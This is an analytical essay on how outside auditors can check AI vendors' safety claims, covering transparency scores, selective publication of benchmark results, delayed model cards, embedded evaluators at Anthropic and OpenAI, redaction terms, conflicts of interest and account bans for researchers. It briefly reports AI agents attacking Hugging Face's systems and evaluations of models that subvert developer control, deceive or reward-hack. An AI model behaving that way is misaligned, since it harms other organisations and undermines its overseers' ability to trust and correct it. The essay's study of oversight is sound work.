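| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | Naming the outside bodies that tested the model before release | How long they had, and what they found |
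| Reproducibility of risk tests | Releasing the code and prompts | Whether the test measures the right thing |
| Bug bounty | Running a public reward scheme that covers the model | Which kinds of failure qualify for a reward |
| Safe harbour | Disclosing the policy on legal action against good-faith researchers | Whether the policy protects them |

As worded, the items on specialized access and safe harbour reward disclosure, so a company could earn either point by stating plainly that it offers outsiders nothing. That is reasonable for an index of transparency, but a high score doesn't prove that a company is easy to audit. The index also doesn't test whether the disclosures are true. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers of their results have to guess how much of the test material the models were trained on.

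### Selection before publication

A vendor can mislead readers with a correctly measured result if it chooses which result to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies tested several private model variants there and published only the highest-scoring one. Meta tested 27 private variants before launching Llama 4.

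Every score includes some luck, and picking the highest of many favours the lucky ones. If 27 variants are equally good, the best measured score will on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, but a reader who sees only one score can't tell how much.

The same thing can happen with the 99% claim. Suppose the vendor has 27 versions of its assistant, each with a true block rate of 98%, and tests each on a fresh set of 1,000 harmful prompts. A typical version answers about 20 of them. The best of the 27 will probably answer about 12, for a rate of 98.8%, which the vendor can round to 99% on its website. The published interval would not reveal the problem, because its formula assumes a single test. The vendor would have to disclose that it ran 27 tests, or run a new test on the best version and publish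 that result.

### Late and missing cards

According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was significantly late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers questioned Google's delay because the company had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

A late model card is harmful because customers, journalists and other companies form their opinion of a model in the first weeks, when the launch announcement is the only description available. An auditor who finds a fault in the card a month later has to persuade people who have already built products on the model. By then the vendor may also have changed the system prompt or filters, so the auditor can no longer repeat the tests on the system the card describes.

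A vendor that publishes no card may still have tested its model, and anyone could at least download Meta's model and test it. Without a card for a closed model, outsiders would not know which risks the vendor had looked for.

### A 98% claim that regulators challenged

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, took action against Workado, a company that had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In its complaint, the Commission cited independent testing in which the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if half the texts came from AI.

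According to the complaint, the problem was that the model behind the tool had been trained to classify academic writing, but Workado also sold it for blog posts and other general content. Documentation would have stated what kind of text was used in the test, so a marketing agency could have seen that the figure didn't apply to its work.

The order settling the case against Workado requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about the effectiveness of AI-detection products when it makes the claim, and to keep that evidence. This standard is weaker than the test for documentation because the company need not publish the evidence. Customers therefore have to trust that the evidence exists, although a regulator can demand to see it.

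### Public and private wording of one estimate

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI was making the company's own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

METR also read a private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two:

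| | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | Below 2 | Just below 2 |
| Direction of likely error | Not given | More likely too high than too low |
| Chance that it exceeds 2 | Not given | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

METR used figures in the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The 1.5% gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny for an estimate this uncertain.

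Anthropic's public sentence gave readers a limit, although the company's own estimate was a range, and it left out the more worrying end of that range. The sentence was not false, because it matched the company's central estimate, and the company believed that any error was probably on the high side. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which someone who read only the public sentence would have had little reason to suspect.

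Secrecy does not explain the shorter wording well. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, yet the private wording became public, so by November the company apparently did not consider it too sensitive. Outsiders had gone without it for almost twelve weeks. METR had already objected to the February report in the series, concluding in its review that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

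The August report was unusually candid in other places. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also disclosed something no marketing department would choose to publish: filters meant to stop its models from helping build biological weapons had been off for 11 months in chats with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious thing in the document. Mowshowitz came away with a moderately better opinion of the company, on the assumption that it was not silently leaving out the worst, which outsiders can't test from the report.

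### Vendors' reasons for saying less

Security is a good reason to withhold some details, such as working attacks and classifier thresholds, but not most of what the test for documentation requires. An attacker gains nothing from the name of the snapshot, the date of the test, the number of prompts or the confidence interval. An attacker could learn from the success rate at ten tries that repeated attempts help, but would find that out within minutes anyway.

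The competitive argument for withholding information is strongest for training methods and research results. Anthropic cited competition as the reason for its redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the transparency index, the least disclosed subjects include training data and computing power, details of which could help a rival. IBM still scored 95 and answered six questions that no other company did, but its example is only partly relevant because it sells to businesses that value such disclosure and has fewer cutting-edge secrets. Competition can't explain the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found, however. For example, 93.9% of results omitted the temperature used in the benchmark test, which wouldn't help a rival build a better model.

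Vendors can also argue that few readers want 186 pages. The policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed had little time for technical detail and wanted clear conclusions. The researchers therefore presented the same record in two ways. The research view lists the missing settings, while the summary view has a plain sentence explaining that nobody documented how the model was prompted. A vendor can likewise publish a short summary, but it still needs a full report for the summary to link to.

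Some companies gave other reasons for not taking part in the index. One told the researchers that such transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses, yet the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Another said its team was too busy. That is more believable for a small company, since participants had four weeks to answer 100 questions, or up to six on request. But a vendor that has run a test properly already has the version, settings and number of prompts in its logs, and could publish them automatically.

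### Certificates and trust-centre pages

Many vendors have a trust centre, a web page that displays security certificates and offers policies and audit reports to customers. These pages are more than advertising, because an outside assessor has usually done some checking for each certificate. But the common certificates cover how the company manages its work, and none of them measures the model's answers.

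| Certificate or report | What the assessor examines | Use in an audit of the 99% claim |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The design of the company's controls, such as who can enter its systems, on one date | Shows that rules for protecting logs existed |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether those controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months | Gives some grounds to trust that nobody altered the logs in that period |
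| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company's system for managing information security | Suggests that the auditor's test prompts will be reasonably safe with the vendor |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing AI, including how it assesses risks | Shows that somebody is responsible for testing the safeguards |

A vendor could hold all the certifications it advertises even if its assistant answered half of the harmful requests it received. The standard for managing AI requires a company to assess its risks and act on them, but it doesn't set a minimum share of harmful requests that the assistant must block. An assessor would check that the vendor has a testing procedure and follows it, but would not normally rerun the tests.

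A certificate's scope may also include the business API but not the consumer app, or the company's offices but not the data centres it rents. The logo on the trust-centre page rarely shows this scope. An auditor should ask for the full SOC 2 report, which defines the system the assessor examined and, for Type 2, lists the controls that failed during the review period.

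## Access that vendors grant by agreement

To check a vendor's claim that its assistant blocks 99% of harmful requests, an auditor needs the run counts, the classifier decisions, the raw reasoning and the full red-team report. Vendors publish almost none of these, so the auditor has to negotiate for them unless a law requires the vendor to hand them over. The agreement determines what the auditor can see and how much of it becomes public.

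According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR's first agreements, for tests of GPT-4 and Claude, did not give it enough access for a proper evaluation or the right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, so it did not regard the work as auditing. By 2025, vendors were sharing more of the model itself. OpenAI reported in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. Several agreements made in 2026 also cover documents, internal data and conversations with staff.

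### What an agreement has to settle

| Term | What it decides | How it could weaken an audit of the 99% claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, tests and claims the auditor may examine | The auditor may test the model but not the classifiers, which do most of the blocking |
| Staff approval | Who on the auditor's team may take part | The vendor rejects the person who broke its safeguards last year |
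| Payment | Who pays, and whether any money depends on the result | An auditor who hopes for another contract describes a 96% block rate as "broadly consistent" with the claim |
| Contact with employees | Whom the auditor may talk to, and whether the vendor has to know | The engineer who knows that the vendor ran the test five times is not on the list |
| Redaction | What the vendor may remove before publication | The vendor removes the low block rate for poisons and leaves the overall rate |
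| Publication | Whether and when the auditor may publish | The report appears after the vendor has replaced the model |
| Describing limits | Whether the auditor may say what it did not get | Readers assume that the auditor saw all 5,000 transcripts when it saw 2,000 |

The other restrictions do less harm when auditors are allowed to disclose them. An auditor who receives 2,000 of 5,000 transcripts and can say so will produce a modest but honest report. Readers may be misled more by an auditor who receives 4,900 and can't mention the missing 100, since those could contain the failures.

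### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI models, wrote a standard called *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish with their reports. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to write the standard, groups its requirements under five headings. As SecureBio applies them, they are:

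- **Access and resources.** The evaluator discloses which configurations of the model it had, and says so if its access was insufficient.
- **Conflicts of interest.** The vendor has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and no funding depends on the results. The evaluator discloses its funding and any other conflicts.
- **Autonomy.** The evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the text.
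- **Transparency.** The report gives enough detail about the tests, tools and settings for a reader to interpret the results.
- **Sensitive information.** The vendor can have confidential information removed, but not poor results. The evaluator says whether the removals materially affect its conclusions.

On this reading, AEF-1 does not set a minimum depth of access. An evaluator with an ordinary API account could comply by admitting that the account was not enough. The standard is therefore a good test of whether a report is honest about the evaluation's conditions, but not of whether they were adequate.

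In September 2026, more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed a more demanding letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says embedded evaluators, who work inside a vendor's offices and systems, should have the same access as the vendor's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders. They should also be able to talk to staff one to one and contact the company's board directly. Redactions should be time-limited and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Evaluators also need protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

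### METR's exercise with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report about all four.

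None of the companies had a right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, for notice only, and METR made only minor changes in response. This gave METR more autonomy than it had in some of its earlier work, which a company had to approve before publication.

METR also lists the compromises it made:

- Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information.
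- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted this explicitly only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.
- It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

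Letting companies leave without disclosure could do the most damage. Suppose five companies had joined and the one with the weakest safeguards had left after reading its private report. The public report would have covered only the other four, and readers could not have told from it that a fifth had joined. Requiring METR to disclose any exit would have prevented this, though some companies might then have refused to join.

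METR says it made these choices partly because it needed good relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions and wants clearer rules about disclosure in future exercises. An evaluator that publishes its own compromises deserves some extra trust, but these compromises also show that a company can get concessions from an evaluator it doesn't control or pay.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

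In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. It also reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

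METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

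Anthropic announced these terms for METR. They come close to the letter's conditions on access and go beyond AEF-1 on redaction, because METR can dispute a removal as well as describe its effect. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected that comparison in September, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The October terms partly answer this criticism, because an evaluator that can publish without permission can embarrass a company, and a company that expelled METR after a critical report would have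 to explain why. But bank examiners' authority comes from law, so a bank cannot expel them. Gyges is right that even a good contract does not give an evaluator that kind of authority.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which develops tools for studying the inside of models. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's announcement, and OpenAI's descriptions as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

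| Assessor | Subject | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control during training, tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people inside OpenAI for four months; selected models and versions saved during training; training data, test results, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed | Versions saved during the run, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within these limits |
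| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses; raw chains of thought, many old transcripts, and OpenAI's written safety arguments |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Researchers who use Goodfire's own platform to analyse the models' internals |

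This arrangement gives Apollo much more than an API account. If Apollo's six people work full time, they will spend about 100 person-weeks on the project, while the blue team in the UK government's sandbagging game had about six person-weeks. OpenAI has also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right Apollo treats as essential to the pilot.

The agreements still fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but reads the announcement as a retreat from the September pledge. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said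 the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models.

#### Approved employees and formal attestations

Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

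Apollo also cannot use information from discussions with OpenAI employees in its published work unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo establishes the same fact independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an auditor is checking the 99% claim under these terms, and an engineer mentions that the vendor ran the test five times and published the best result. The auditor has three options:

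1. Ask the vendor to attest that it ran five tests. If it agrees, the auditor can publish a statement that the vendor cannot easily disown.
2. Look for the other four runs in the logs. If the auditor finds them, the engineer's remark is no longer needed.
3. Report that the vendor declined to attest to something about the number of tests, and that the auditor therefore cannot confirm the 99%.

There is a reasonable case for such a rule, because employees can be wrong or know only part of the story, and the rule prevents an offhand remark from becoming a published finding. It works well when the auditor has good access to logs and can check what employees say against them. With poor access, the auditor depends on the vendor to confirm facts against the vendor's own interest.

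The rule may also discourage people from talking, because a vendor that receives a request for an attestation learns that somebody has raised the subject. If only eight approved people knew about it, the vendor can make a fair guess at who it was.

Employees at OpenAI have some reason for that worry. The company dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Whichever account is right, an employee deciding whether to speak to an assessor will probably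 remember the case. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the November conditions unacceptable.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She argued that interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. She also objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

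OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. The point about standards is weaker than it looks, because AEF-1 existed by May, when METR used its checklist, and the Forum's letter on embedding came out two months before OpenAI's announcement. Neither is an official standard, but OpenAI could have started from them. A vendor has a better case for limiting access to Slack, since the messages contain personal matters and customers' information. It could let auditors search selected channels instead, as it can let them read production logs on its premises.

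#### Findings about models that only OpenAI uses

Transluce is not allowed to publish anything it finds about internal-only models. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this restriction, because a report on an unreleased model would reveal to competitors what the company is about to sell.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on the findings. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. This meets part of the letter's condition about access to boards.

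The public gets much less from the arrangement. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models and badly on the internal one, its public report could describe only the good result. Transluce can say that a restriction affected its conclusions, which would warn a careful reader, but the reader couldn't tell whether the gap was minor or serious. Letting Transluce publish after a fixed delay would protect OpenAI's launch plans while withholding much less from the public.

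### Access to training instead of products

Very little of this new access concerns the products that customers use. OpenAI says its initial assessments cover alignment and safeguards "for models during training and internal use". METR's pilot with the four companies dealt with agents inside those companies, and its later work at Anthropic with the pace of the company's research.

Evaluators asked for this focus because tests of the finished model come too late for some risks. Apollo Research cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example and adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. That argument is strong for the risk of losing control of an AI system.

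An embedded auditor could check the 99% claim more easily than an outsider, but only if the agreement covers the deployed system. Otherwise, METR could spend a year in the vendor's offices without ever sending a harmful request to the consumer app, which would not help a hospital that wants to know whether the claim is true.

Testing before release is closer to what the hospital needs. SecureBio asks vendors for two snapshots of a model. The first should be as close as possible to the version they will deploy, with its tools, reasoning settings and safeguards, and the second should have no safety filters or safety training. SecureBio has assessed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol this way. When public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement so that readers do not depend on the vendor's summary.

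SecureBio also protects its tests from the vendor. It keeps one set of tasks secret and regularly compares a model's scores on this set with its scores on the others. A model that scores 90% on shared tasks and 70% on secret ones may have learned the shared tasks in training. SecureBio reports only summary statistics, so that a vendor cannot identify particular questions and improve the model's answers to them.

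A vendor can also agree not to see the auditor's test prompts. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this to matter most for tests of hacking ability and tests by government bodies. An auditor checking the 99% claim could then reuse the same 1,000 prompts after the next update without worrying that the vendor had trained on them.

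### METR's November report as a test of redaction

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 shows that a vendor can limit the evidence an auditor sees. METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

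METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also publish its main estimate, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and say that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. But METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

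METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe even in the table, because a clear description would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to protect.

These redactions hurt readers more because the evidence was unclear. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Opinions from outside experts would have been particularly useful, but those experts could not examine the evidence. They can see how wide METR's range is but have to rely on METR's judgment of where in that range the answer probably lies.

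Anthropic defends this arrangement by saying it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the material to an evaluator who can publish reasoned conclusions. That is better than showing it to nobody. METR also didn't just adopt Anthropic's conclusions, since METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

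METR's three redaction statements from 2026 differ enough to be informative:

- In the report on four companies, it said that it knew of no redacted information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.
- In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, it said that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions.
- In the November assessment, it said that most of the best evidence was missing.

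Those few sentences let readers trust the three reports to different degrees. If METR had lacked the right to publish the sentences in its November report, the report would have looked short and thin on evidence, and readers could reasonably have blamed METR.

Redaction terms vary a lot between agreements:

| Agreement | What the vendor can have removed | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
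| METR with four companies, February to March | Any non-public information about the company | METR reported only the removals that it judged highly relevant |
| METR's November report on Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| METR at Anthropic, terms announced in October | Narrow categories defined in advance | Whether METR thinks the redactions were justified |
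| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions, and which attestations OpenAI declined |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results about internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| SecureBio's general practice | Confidential business information and dangerous material, but not poor results | Whether redactions materially affect the conclusions |

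Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so the right to redact "non-public information" gives the vendor control over almost all the evidence, though not over the conclusions.

The November report is therefore not a fair test of the narrower terms that Anthropic announced in October, which might have preserved some of the evidence. But the categories in those terms include details of model architecture, which a vendor could interpret broadly enough to cover a lot of information about how it improves its models. The next METR report from inside Anthropic should show how narrow the categories are in practice, particularly if METR says which redactions it disagreed with.

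### Payment and other ties

Payment is the easiest conflict of interest to rule out. METR takes no money from the companies for this work. Transluce is not taking any for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. SecureBio sometimes asks a company to cover the cost of an assessment, and discloses whether it did. All three approaches are compatible with AEF-1 because no payment depends on the findings.

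*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several other ties that the AEF-1 checklist would miss. One question is whether any of the evaluation staff simultaneously work for the vendor or its direct competitors. Someone who left the vendor last month, or who is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

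In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the checklist entry for simultaneous employment was "No", although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. He also points to a researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the report covering OpenAI. That report's checklist does not mention this.

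An extra line or two in the checklist would fix this. OpenAI's protocols already have a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually means a required gap between working for one side and working for the other. Banning people with conflicts outright would have a much bigger downside, because few people understand how the leading companies train and test their models, and many of them learned it by working there.

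Gyges applies a stricter standard. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people whose books they were checking would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the same rules applied. He is probably right about the rules, but they suit a profession with many qualified people who have no ties to those they audit, and AI evaluation does not have that yet. For now, the letter's proposal to embed several organisations with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements seems more practical than looking for one evaluator with no ties.

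Goodfire is the least clear case among OpenAI's four assessors. Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 bars the vendor under examination from controlling the evaluator but doesn't bar a competitor from doing so, though Goodfire would have to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined, according to a press report that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a customer should not count it as a third-party audit.

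Even an evaluator with no financial or personal ties to a vendor usually wants to be invited back. AEF-1 cannot remove that incentive, as Bak-Coleman points out, and METR's account of its pilot illustrates it. A vendor could weaken the incentive by signing a multi-year agreement that bars it from terminating over a critical report. The funding that the letter proposes would help with salaries but would not secure continued access.

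### What each vendor has granted

The table lists the main items as of early December 2026. The letter on embedding cites supportive posts from September by the heads of Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but the posts are not agreements.

| Vendor | Provided | Refused or limited | Undisclosed or unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal models, raw chains of thought and internal information for METR (February–March); private risk report and internal data (August–October); employee-like access for six METR staff (announced 15 October) | Most of METR's most informative evidence removed from publication (5 November) | Outcome of early talks with Hugging Face and others |
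| OpenAI | Early and final versions of o3 (2025); internal models, raw chains of thought and internal information for METR (February–March); raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol for METR (June); four embedded assessments (announced 16 November) | No access to internal Slack; no free contact with unapproved employees for Apollo; no publication by Transluce on internal-only models | Terms of a broader Transluce assessment, intended for early 2027; a further METR test of monitoring, agreed only in outline |
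| Google | Internal models, raw chains of thought and internal information for METR (February–March); pilot in which it cannot see the test prompts (described in August) | No specific refusal made public in METR's summary | What it asked METR to redact; terms of any embedding |
| Meta | Internal models, raw chains of thought and internal information for METR (February–March) | No specific refusal made public in METR's summary | What it asked METR to redact; terms of any embedding |
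| xAI | Not a named participant in METR's exercise | No refusal established | Terms of the embedding that Elon Musk supported in September |
| Amazon | Not a named participant in METR's exercise | No refusal established | Terms of any deeper access |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and other leading Chinese developers | Downloadable weights for many models, which METR has tested without the companies' involvement | No refusal established | Terms of any access to internal models, logs or staff |

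A company missing from METR's exercise did not necessarily refuse to take part. METR may not have invited it, and because of the silent-exit rule, readers cannot tell from the list whether it refused. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have restrictions listed under "refused or limited", largely because they agreed to more and their evaluators could say what they did not get. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If it does, publishing a list of the companies it invited would make the emptier rows much easier to interpret.

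## Access without the vendor's agreement

An auditor who has no agreement with a vendor can buy an ordinary account, study a model with downloadable weights, rely on what the law makes public, or work for one of the vendor's customers. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and publicly accessible products.

### What a paid account can establish

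Without the vendor's agreement, a researcher with a paid account can still do some of the work needed to check a claim such as "our assistant blocks 99% of harmful requests".

| Question | What the researcher can find out | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| How many harmless requests does the assistant refuse? | A rate with a confidence interval | Cost |
| Has the system changed since last month? | Whether its answers to a fixed set of harmless prompts have changed | Needs answers saved earlier |
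| How many harmful requests get through? | A rate for the researcher's own prompts | Terms of use forbid the test, and a ban can end it |
| Which component blocked a request? | Sometimes a partial answer, from the error code | The researcher can't switch anything off |
| How did the vendor arrive at 99%? | Nothing | Needs the vendor's transcripts and run counts |

Money is rarely the biggest problem in testing a chat assistant. Suppose the vendor charges $15 per million output tokens and the average answer is 500 tokens long. Sending 1,000 prompts 100 times each would produce 50 million tokens and cost $750. If the vendor limits the account to 50 requests a minute, the test would take about 33 hours. Testing agents costs far more, because a single task can take hundreds of calls.

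### Terms of use and account bans

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from bypassing the company's safeguards "by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" without prior authorization. The policy gives jailbreaking as an example, but a set of 1,000 bluntly worded harmful prompts would probably break the rule too. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow down the account, suspend it or close it.

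OpenAI's rule appears to be broader. The copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* in the documentation of the data company Databricks prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" as well as circumventing safeguards. Read literally, that covers a researcher who never attempts a jailbreak.

These terms also make it harder to repeat tests from accounts that the vendor cannot connect to the audit. Anthropic forbids users to create multiple accounts to avoid detection, or to use a second account after a ban. An invited auditor can get written permission for undisclosed accounts before the audit starts, but an uninvited researcher has to either break the rules or skip the repeat tests.

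*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, but it withholds most details to protect the researchers. In the case it describes, an artist found that the image generator Midjourney reproduced existing work, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

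This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had decided to do such research, so it can't show how common suspensions are. It also leaves out anyone the terms had already deterred. Longpre and colleagues observed that researchers may choose milder attacks to avoid trouble, or share serious findings only with close contacts. If so, the public record underrepresents the most dangerous failures.

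### Open-weight models

Researchers can avoid account bans by downloading a model and running it on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues cite this as a reason Meta's Llama models are popular for red-teaming. Downloading also gives researchers the deepest kinds of model access (gradients, activations and fine-tuning) with no deadline. The vendor can still attach conditions. Llama 2's licence, for example, ended a user's right to the model if they used its outputs in litigation over intellectual property.

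Results from testing downloaded weights may be badly wrong for a hosted product. If the vendor behind the 99% claim also published its model's weights, a researcher who ran them locally would be testing the model without its classifiers, and could get harmful answers to 300 of 1,000 prompts instead of 10. The hosted version could also be more dangerous, for instance if it can search the web for details the model doesn't know. Even without such additions, a hosted service may behave differently from the published weights, as the tests of Llama endpoints showed.

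If the vendor publishes no weights, the researcher has to study a different company's model, which can't provide a failure rate for the vendor's product. *FLARE-AI* notes that some flaws affect many companies' systems at once, so attacks that work on the other model may also work on the vendor's product. But the researcher can confirm this only by trying them on the hosted product, which the terms of use forbid.

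### Safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues propose that vendors promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend those people's accounts (a technical safe harbour).

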